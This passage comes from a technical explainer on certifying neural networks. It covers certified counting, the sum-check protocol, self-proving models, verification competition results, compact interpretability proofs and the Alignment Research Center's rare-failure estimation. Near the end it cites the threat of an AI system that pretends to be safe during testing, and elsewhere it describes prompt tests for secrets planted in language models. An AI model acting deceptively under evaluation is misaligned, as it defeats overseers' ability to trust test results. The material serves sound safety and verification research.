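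Earlier tools translated each unit into a long list of "or" clauses, so a few hundred units could produce millions of clauses. The new solver works with the units directly. Suppose a unit x₄ fires exactly when at least two of "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true. If x₄ is 0, the solver can infer that x₁ and x₃ are not both 1. The proof records this as a single step, and the checker confirms it by counting. Yang and colleagues verified this checker down to its machine code.

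To estimate the number of failing inputs, the counter adds random parity conditions, such as "the number of 1s among these bits is odd". Each condition excludes about half of the remaining failing inputs. If 9 failing inputs satisfy all 10 conditions, the estimate is 9 × 2¹⁰ = 9,216. The certificate lists the remaining inputs, and the checker generates and validates a proof that no other failing inputs satisfy every condition.

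| Task | Queries | Certified by Yang and colleagues | Certified by the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that no input fails | 125 | 124 (99%) | 77 (62%) |
| Estimate the number of failures | 960 | 827 (86%) | 41 (4%) |

Each step had a time limit of 500 seconds in the first task and 5,000 seconds in the second. While building these tools, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver that led to wrong conclusions and would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

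The queries come from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), which trained tiny networks, with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, on black-and-white digits of 10 × 10 pixels. The largest network had three hidden blocks, with 200, 100 and 100 units.

Answering each query means counting how many images within a few flipped pixels of a given digit the network misclassifies. With five flipped pixels there are about 75 million such images. Running the largest network on all of them takes about four trillion additions, which an ordinary computer could probably do in minutes, and the count would be exact. Brute force is impossible for some other queries in the 2019 work, with 2⁶⁶ or 2⁹⁶ inputs. An earlier counter estimated the counts for about 95% of those queries within 24 hours, but without certificates.

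The certified counts are also rough. The settings guarantee that an estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability, so an estimate of 9,216 corresponds to a range of 5,120 to about 16,600. The certificate shows that the counter ran correctly given its random choices, but not that the choices were random. A developer who picked the parity conditions could keep trying different sets until one left unusually few failing inputs, so the auditor should pick them.

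Sampling would often be enough for queries like these. In the 2019 experiments, the average share of misclassified images ranged from 10% to 39% across the four original networks and the different numbers of flipped pixels. Testing a thousand random images would estimate such a share to within about three percentage points. Approximate counting is more useful for rare failures, because its relative error does not grow as failures become rarer.

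### The sum-check protocol

An auditor who can question the developer can verify an exact failure count with surprisingly little work. In an interactive proof, a prover (here, the developer) tries to convince a verifier (the auditor) of a claim over several rounds of questions and answers. An honest prover succeeds if the claim is true, but if it is false, every prover fails with high probability, however much computing power it has.

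The sum-check protocol is an interactive proof for sums. The three-bit gate from the first section fails only on a = 1, b = c = 0, so the polynomial

f(a, b, c) = a(1 − b)(1 − c)

is 1 on the failing input and 0 on the other seven. The sum of f over all eight inputs is the failure count. Polynomials are useful here because they also have values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the auditor uses those values to test the prover. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, which we take to be 101.

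The developer claims that the count is 1. In the first round, it adds up f over all values of b and c while leaving a as a variable. The result is a, because only b = c = 0 contributes. The auditor checks that the values of this expression at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 1, and then replaces a with a random number, say 5. The developer now has to prove that f(5, b, c) adds up to 5 over all values of b and c, and they repeat the same steps for b and then c.

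| Round | Developer sends | Auditor's check (values at 0 and 1) | Random number | Claim for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 + 1 = 1 | a = 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5(1 − b) | 5 + 0 = 5 | b = 7 | −30 |
| 3 | −30(1 − c) | −30 + 0 = −30 | c = 3 | 60 |

Finally, the auditor calculates f(5, 7, 3) = 5 × (−6) × (−2) = 60. This matches the last claim, so the auditor accepts the count.

Suppose the developer instead claims that the gate never fails. Sending the correct first message, a, would expose the lie because it adds up to 1, so the developer has to send something else, such as the constant 0. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at a = 0. When the auditor picks a = 5, the developer is committed to the false claim that f(5, b, c) adds up to 0. It has to lie again in the next two rounds, and if it sends 0 each time, it finally claims that f(5,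 7, 3) is 0. The auditor calculates that the value is 60 and rejects the claim.

The auditor fails to detect this only if it randomly picks a = 0, b = 1 or c = 1, which has a probability of about 3%. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the probability would be about one in 10¹⁸. The developer can't tailor a message to the next random number, because it has to send the message before seeing that number.

The same method works for larger circuits. The auditor replaces "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The messages become polynomials of higher degree. Different polynomials of higher degree can agree at more points, so the prime has to be larger. For formulas with n variables, the protocol takes about n rounds, and the auditor's total work is polynomial in the size of the formula, even though counting the failures exactly is #P-complete. *State of the Art Report* (2023)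 cites Shamir's 1992 theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, so in principle the approach also covers the hardest verification problems for quantised networks.

The prover's work, however, is exponential in general, because its first message requires adding up f over all settings of the other n − 1 bits. A cleverer protocol can't avoid this for every circuit, because an honest prover has to know the count, and computing it is #P-complete. The prover can sometimes use a circuit's structure to do less work. Here, f is a product of separate factors for a, b and c, so the prover can add up each factor on its own without listing the inputs.

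Interactive proofs have begun to appear in verification software. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that certifies its results interactively. A model checker is a program that tests whether a system's possible behaviours meet a specification. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to formalise and verify the protocol.

### Proofs of a count in a single message

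A transcript of the sum-check protocol convinces only the auditor who picked the random numbers, because anyone else has to consider that the developer might have known them in advance. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) shows how to prove a count in a single message, which any number of auditors can check with their own random numbers.

On the three-bit gate, the idea amounts to stopping after the first round. The developer sends the expression a, and the auditor picks a = 5 and adds up f(5, b, c) over all four settings of b and c. The total is 5, as it should be. Williams does this with half of the input bits in place of a. He packs n/2 bits into a single number x between 0 and 2^(n/2) − 1, and uses polynomials that recover each bit from x. The proof is then a polynomial in x that gives, for each setting of the first half, the number of accepted settings of the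 second half. The auditor does the following:

1. Pick a random value of x and calculate what the polynomial should be there, by adding up about 2^(n/2) terms.
2. Reject the proof if the developer's polynomial gives a different value.
3. Otherwise, evaluate the polynomial at all 2^(n/2) settings of the first half and add up the results to get the count.

The theorem covers circuits in which each gate has a bounded number of inputs and the depth grows more slowly than n. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size qualify, because a small circuit of logarithmic depth can replace each threshold gate. Ignoring smaller factors, the proof has about 2^(n/2) bits and takes about 2^(n/2) steps to check. A shorter proof is possible, but a proof of length 2^ℓ takes about 2^(n−ℓ) steps to check.

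| Input bits | Proof length and auditor's steps | Developer's steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about a million | about a trillion |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |
| 4,096 | about 10⁶¹⁶ | about 10¹²³³ |

At 40 bits, the proof saves the auditor a lot of work. At 100 bits, a well-equipped auditor could check a proof, but no developer could produce one by the general method. With c rounds of interaction, Williams reduces the auditor's time to about 2^(n/(c+1)). For 100 input bits, nine rounds would cut this time from 2⁵⁰ to about 2¹⁰, again ignoring smaller factors, but the developer would still have to work with all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

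The auditor's random number is essential. The obvious way to check the proof without randomness is to try about 2^(n/2) values of x, each taking about 2^(n/2) steps, which is no better than running the circuit on every input. The underlying task is to decide whether two one-variable polynomials, each given by a circuit, are equal. For degree n, this takes about n steps with randomness and n² without. Williams shows that even a deterministic check in n^1.999 steps, with the help of a written proof, would imply new circuit lower bounds, so removing the randomness from this step faces the same obstacle as estimating acceptance probabilities.

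Proving how many inputs fail is worthwhile only when the limit on failures is too small to test by sampling, or when the auditor needs the exact number.

Interaction can also help when test data is scarce. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed in 2021 that a learner prove to a verifier that its model is approximately correct on average. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) builds such protocols for certain classes of Boolean functions, aiming to let the verifier use far fewer queries or examples than the learner. These protocols are closer to a certificate for almost all inputs than an exact count is, because they allow the model a small share of errors.

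### Models that prove their own answers

Instead of proving something about the whole network, a developer can train the network to prove each answer it gives. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call such networks self-proving models. A person designs a checking program for one task, and the model has to convince it. Two guarantees apply:

- For every input, and for every model, the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.
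- On inputs from a stated distribution, this particular model gives an answer that the program accepts with probability at least β.

The first guarantee depends only on the checking program, so it holds even if the model is malicious. The second depends on training. Together they imply that the model is correct on at least a fraction β − s of inputs.

The experiment uses greatest common divisors. If a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, it can prove this by supplying 3 and −2. The program checks that 6 divides both inputs and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides this combination, so none is larger than 6. A wrong answer never passes, so s is 0.

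Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

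Learning to prove an answer was much harder than learning to give it. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which produces the proof by repeated division. Models trained on only the first few steps also proved answers that take more steps, so they hadn't merely memorised how to carry out those steps. The task is only a test case, since a short program can compute greatest common divisors.

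The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. According to its latest version, developers have since widely adopted a form of its reward method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to train language models. But rewarding a model for accepted answers during training guarantees nothing about its later answers unless the user also runs the checking program on them.

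Each task needs its own checking program and, in these experiments, its own model. For tasks where nobody can write such a program, other researchers train the checker as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced games between a learned prover and a learned verifier, with the caveat that the resulting protocols might not be mathematically sound. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies checking by a person who may make mistakes.

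*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a strict guarantee for learned checkers. It starts with a finite list of candidate checkers known to include a perfect one. Its algorithm accepts a piece of reasoning only if every candidate that fits the training data accepts it. The perfect checker always fits the data, so the algorithm never accepts faulty reasoning. However, the bound on the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so the bound is useless if the candidates are all possible settings of a large network's weights.

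### A proof for each answer or a certificate for the network

A certificate for almost all inputs describes a network before anyone uses it and covers a stated distribution. A user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is one of the rare failures. A proof that an individual answer is correct rules out a failure for that input. The proof remains valid if the distribution changes, if an attacker chose the input, or if the developer has secretly replaced the network, but someone has to run the checking program on every answer.

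Proofs of individual answers also avoid the hardness of analysing a network. If a system releases an answer only when the checking program accepts it, then for every input the system releases a wrong answer with probability at most s, and nobody has to examine the weights. The model doesn't need to supply a proof if the program can check the answer on its own, as two threshold gates can for binary addition.

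The system may still fail to answer, and the first guarantee does not limit how often. With the best model for greatest common divisors, it would withhold about 4% of answers, most of them correct. Amit and colleagues measured that share by random testing, so it depends on the distribution of inputs. A mathematician who gets no proof can ask again or use another method, but a collision-avoidance system has to choose a manoeuvre in time. Its developer would need to certify a fallback, or show in advance that the network almost always produces an answer that passes the check.

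## What verification tools have proved about trained networks

When there is no time to check each answer, a developer has to prove something about the network in advance. Verification tools regularly prove properties of trained networks with up to a few million weights, and sometimes of larger ones, but most of these proofs cover only small regions of inputs. Proofs that bound the fraction of all inputs on which a network fails exist only for much smaller networks.

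### Interval bounds on two units

Most verifiers start by calculating a range for each unit's value. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x + y) and h₂ = max(0, x − y).

The output is z = h₁ + h₂. The claim that z never exceeds 2.5 is true, because the largest possible value of z is 2.

Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are too loose to prove the claim because the last addition ignores that both units depend on the same y. Since h₁ reaches 2 only when y = 1 and h₂ only when y = −1, they can't both reach 2 at once. In a deep network, bounds can loosen this way at every layer.

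DeepPoly, a popular method, loses less because it also keeps linear bounds that express each unit in terms of earlier ones. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024), in *ConstraintFlow*, set out its rules for a ReLU unit whose incoming sum s lies between l and u:

- If s is never negative, the unit's output equals s.
- If s is never positive, the output is 0.
- If s can have either sign, the output is at least 0 and at most u(s − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve.

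In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each unit's output is at most s/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives

z ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2 ≤ 3.

The y terms cancel because the method substitutes all the way back to the inputs before it inserts any numbers. Singh and colleagues say this substitution is the most computationally demanding step of the analysis. The bound has fallen from 4 to 3, which is still not low enough.

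### Splitting the undecided units

The verifier now splits an undecided unit, h₁, into two cases, off and on. If h₁ is off, z equals h₂, which is at most 2. If h₁ is on, the upper bound on z is (x + y) + (x − y)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits h₂ as well. With both units on, z = 2x, and with only h₁ on, z = x + y. z is therefore at most 2 in all three cases, which proves the claim.

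This procedure is called branch and bound. Good bounds settle many units without a split, so the difficulty of verifying a network depends on how it is written as well as on what it computes. A tool called Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them to compute the same function with more undecided units.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares tools on rented machines that cost the same. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds.

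α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won both years. In the 2026 regular track, Ladner and colleagues credit it with solving 3,164 queries (94%), of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. A deliberately simple baseline, which searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 (46%).

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that a proof covers | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
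|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | A range of flight situations | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the rewordings of one sentence | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one picture | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one picture | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
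| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to one picture | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |

Network size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. On the traffic-sign queries, the tools found counterexamples for 36 and proved none of the properties. Several tools solved all 100 networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so the worst-case hardness of verification did not stop them at that size.

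The share of queries solved depends on how the organisers and proposers chose them. For the transformers, the proposers removed pictures that a simple bound could handle or for which they had found a counterexample. Another benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove, and deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 queries. On the full test sets for those networks, α,β-CROWN had left only 2,994 of 60,000 queries (5%) undecided.

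### How far to trust a "verified" result

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query. They give a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, but they generally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its proposers removed most of the queries with counterexamples. ACT's result is therefore weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

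One benchmark tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples where standard searches are likely to miss them. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave eight.

On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and violated. This probably happened because tools still receive credit for counterexamples that are valid only up to rounding, although such counterexamples can't overturn a proof.

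Some tools also report success without a proof in the usual sense. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Vibecheck, the runner-up, raises a different question of trust because its developers wrote it with an AI coding assistant over two months. It solved 3,108 regular queries with no recorded errors. The organisers want to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

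### The space between the regions

About two thirds of the regular queries concern a small region around one picture or sentence. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, each stored as one of 256 levels. If each value can move up or down by one level, a single proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures, far more than anyone could test. But two ordinary photographs of a cat differ by much more than one level in most places, so a proof about one photograph does not cover the other or the pictures between them.

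Sampling can connect these local proofs to a statement about a distribution. One of the specially trained networks classified 83.5% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value would cause an error. If the pictures are a random sample from the distribution of interest, then with 95% confidence the share of that distribution with such a proof is within about one percentage point of 66%, well short of "almost all". For another network and changes of up to 8/255, the certified share was 35.5%.

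Tools have proved properties over the whole input space of some networks with few inputs. The controller benchmark has two to six inputs, and its properties must hold for every state in the bounded space. α,β-CROWN proved six of these properties and refuted the other six. Five tools also solved every query about a family of randomly generated networks with two inputs, some with tens of millions of parameters. Each query covered an entire square of inputs.

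### Bounding the failure fraction of a region

A verifier can also bound how often a network fails. Li and colleagues' method does this by searching for parts of a region that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Boetius, Leue and Sutter have applied branch and bound to probabilistic properties of this kind.

Suppose x and y are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the requirement is now that z be at most 1.2. The network fails on exactly 24% of the square. A verifier that uses only interval bounds can approach this figure as follows:

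1. Start with the whole square as one box.
2. Calculate a range for z on each box.
3. If the whole range is at most 1.2, add the box's probability to the safe total. If the whole range is above 1.2, add it to the failing total.
4. Cut every other box into four equal boxes and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the remaining boxes have a small enough total probability.

| Side of the smallest boxes | Proved safe | Proved failing | Undecided | Guaranteed range for the failure fraction |
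|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 1/4 | 59.4% | 15.6% | 25% | 15.6% to 40.6% |
| 1/8 | 70.3% | 17.2% | 12.5% | 17.2% to 29.7% |
| 1/16 | 74.0% | 19.7% | 6.3% | 19.7% to 26.0% |

The failing boxes lie inside the set of unsafe inputs, and the failing and undecided boxes together cover that set. The method can stop at any time and still give a valid range for the set's size.

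Reaching the last row takes 237 boxes. Each further round roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes and halves their total probability. Narrowing the range to one in a million would take 16 more rounds and leave about four million undecided boxes.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of input variables. With six variables, cutting every side in half turns one box into 64, and about 32 of these typically still touch the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. At that rate, about 20 rounds would produce 10³⁰ boxes. Linear bounds and careful choices of where to cut can greatly reduce this number, but the growth is basically the same in the worst case.

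Random sampling avoids this growth. Ten thousand tests would estimate the 24% to within about 0.8 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Proving that there are no failures can be easier than measuring a failure fraction precisely. If the requirement were z ≤ 2.5, the undecided boxes would disappear after a few rounds, because no input comes close to violating it. When some inputs fail and others pass, there are always undecided boxes along the boundary between them.

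Splitting on units instead of inputs would give the exact answer here. Within each on/off case, z is linear and the failing inputs form a polygon whose area is easy to calculate. NNV can construct the complete set of failing inputs in a similar way for some networks. In many dimensions, however, there may be a huge number of such regions, and calculating their volumes also takes a lot of computation.

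### Checking every prompt on a list

An auditor can test a language model on every prompt in a finite set, even though text doesn't form a continuous region that a verifier could cut into boxes. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, did this with language models in which they had planted secrets. For each secret, they defined 4,096 prompts and recorded whether the model revealed it.

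In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt caused a leak. An auditor who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts for each combination would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of these combinations. This is consistent with the zero-failure rule, under which 256 clean tests support only the claim that fewer than about 1.2% of prompts leak. That allows nearly 50 leaking prompts out of 4,096.

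The full check gives an exact failure count, but only for the 4,096 prompts and the way the model was run. Processing prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict on one of 48 combinations involving fine-tuned models.

For some very simple attention models, reading the weights can replace the full check. An attention head's output is a weighted average A/B, where A and B are both sums of contributions from individual tokens. Suppose the model leaks when A/B + c is positive, for some constant c. Since B is positive, this happens exactly when A + cB is positive, and A + cB is also a sum over tokens. An algorithm can therefore find the worst prompt by choosing the worst token at each position, without trying every combination. Feng and Stiller extend this to models in which earlier layers look only at short stretches of neighbouring tokens. With two layers that each attend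 to the whole prompt, the problem is already co-NP-complete.

### Short proofs of a transformer's accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the average accuracy of small trained transformers over their entire input distribution. The researchers trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. All 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, were equally likely. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no other nonlinear units. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

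A proof has two parts. One is a general mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. The other is a run of that program on a particular model's weights. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. To find shorter ones, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task, a practice called mechanistic interpretability. They found that the order of the numbers hardly matters. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to.

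This structure allows the program to check groups of inputs together. In the input 12, 50, 7, 31, for example, the largest number is 50, and the model gives its answer at the position of the last number, 31. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right both on inputs that contain only 50, 31 and 12 and on inputs that contain only 50, 31 and 7, it is also right on the original input. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers.

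Even shorter proofs check two numbers at a time instead of all combinations of three, and assume the worst case for the rest.

| Method | Operations | Average proved accuracy | Largest failure fraction it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 29.8% |
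| Check pairs, with cruder handling of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The second method is about four million times shorter than the first, but the failure fraction it allows is almost 60 times the true one. If the input had ten numbers instead of four, the first method would have to run 69 billion times as many inputs, while the second would need only about six times as much computation, according to its formula. The proved accuracy might also change. Gross and colleagues checked on 604 more models that their proofs carry over to other input lengths.

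The last two rows differ in how they handle a problem that also affected the two-unit network. Suppose one term in a sum is y and another is −y plus a small amount, with y between 0 and 1. The total is always close to 0, but taking the worst case of each term separately gives a lower bound near −1. The better method first moves the predictable part, −y, into the first term, where it cancels the y. This change doubles the proved accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof.

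The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate account of the model gave tighter ones. Many of the short proofs treat the attention scores as depending on a single direction, the size of the number attended to. The bounds tended to be tightest for the models where this was closest to true.

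*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a later paper on interpretability, describes compact proofs mainly as a way to test explanations that researchers have found by other means. A wrong or vague explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, so the method measures how much an explanation accounts for. The paper cites further work with the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

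The original proofs are far from practical as certificates. Random testing of the same transformers would give a much tighter limit on the fraction of inputs on which they fail, with a small chance that the limit is wrong, and the models are small enough to test on every input. They also lack the feed-forward layers and normalisation steps of ordinary transformers.

Gross and colleagues identify small, patternless errors as the main obstacle to scaling up their proofs. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and a simple approximation to the product is accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but there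 may be no short proof of this. The researchers suggest that future work could replace the worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

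## Estimating rare failures from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates, which might cover failures too rare for sampling to find. The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, wants to estimate a network's failure fraction from its weights. Its methods now beat random sampling on some networks with random weights. On trained networks, the best estimates of rare failures still come from methods that search for failing inputs.

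### Three conditions at one in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a model and a "catastrophe detector", a program that takes the model's output and returns 1 if acting on it would be catastrophic. Together they form a checking circuit with its answers reversed, which returns 1 for a failure, so its average output is the failure fraction. The detector may take much longer to run than the model, so the developer can't run it on every answer.

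Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the failure fraction is about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this fraction by sampling the detector's output would take about 10¹⁸ tests, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

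The answer depends entirely on the independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the failure fraction would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. The Center gives a small example of the same mistake, the circuit

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃).

Both brackets are true together on 1/8 of inputs. Each is true on a quarter of inputs, but multiplying those fractions gives 1/16, which is too low because both brackets use x₂. The shared input is visible in the wiring, so a method that reads the circuit can correct for it.

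In a large network, the relevant structure would probably be too complicated for a person to follow, so the Center wants an algorithm to use it instead. The explanation given to that algorithm could be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains why such tiny probabilities might matter. A system that only pretends to be safe during testing could pass every test a developer has time to run. But it would presumably still mistake a test for real use occasionally, so it would be more likely than a harmless system to fail a test, even if both probabilities were far too small to measure.

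### First tests on small transformers

The Center's first experiments on the problem used trained language models with one, two and four layers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model produces next with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, so few that plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

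Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method. One of them, importance sampling, makes the target token appear more often and counts each appearance for less to compensate. One version of importance sampling adjusts the probabilities at each position in the text separately. Another takes a random walk through possible texts, changing one token at a time.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a target token without finding any input that produces it. The better of the two versions runs the model on ordinary random inputs and splits the last layer's list of numbers into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run. From 65,536 runs, this would give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these that lead to the target token.

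Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. The simpler version of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely improved on plain sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones.

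Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates, using other tokens whose probabilities they knew. Nobody would have such data for failures that are too rare to measure. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the Center, calls the outcome a negative result for the Center's methods. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find failing inputs, which is sometimes infeasible. If a network computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function with 256-bit outputs, nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output. But we can easily estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random.

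### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center adopted a more specific goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture that for every network architecture there is an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling, if it also receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The network takes two inputs, a context c and an input x, and the estimator has to predict the average output over all x for a given c. For every setting of the weights there should be an explanation, and for every tolerance ε the estimator should satisfy four requirements:

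- **Time:** it takes at most a constant times as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- **Error:** averaged over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- **Advice:** the explanation is at most a constant times as long as the list of weights.
- **Method:** the estimator is "mechanistic".

The first two requirements match what sampling achieves. With ε² = 1/10,000, the estimator can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network take. If the network fails on 1% of inputs, the permitted error is typically about 0.1 percentage points, the same as the error from 10,000 random tests.

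Without the context, the explanation could just include the answer. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context, so it has to contain something more generally useful.

The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center uses it for estimates deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from examples. Suppose an estimator predicts an average output of 0 from the explanation, then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known structural reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100.

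Random sampling already meets the other three requirements, so this informal one is needed to exclude it. Requiring the estimator to make no random choices wouldn't be enough, because for any given tolerance ε, some fixed list of 1/ε² test inputs does at least as well as an average random sample, and the explanation could contain that list if it is short enough. The Center offers the absence of random or pseudorandom sampling only as a rough guide to what counts as mechanistic.

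The Center believes the principle because a network's average output can't differ greatly from a naive estimate without a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a naive calculation gives 50%. Perhaps different gates share inputs, which the explanation can point out. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to name those ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination.

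Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough to measure rare failures. If the failure fraction is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator has time for a million runs, the permitted error is about 10⁻¹², so an estimator that always returned zero would meet this standard. The Center expects that a method which matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones, but this is a hope that the principle doesn't imply.

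### Random half-spaces

The Center first tried the principle on a geometric problem. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the problem is to find the probability that another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. Each of the k conditions is a threshold gate that fires when a weighted sum is at least 0, and a final gate fires when all k of them do. The answer is therefore the acceptance probability of a depth-two threshold circuit whose inputs are real numbers instead of bits.

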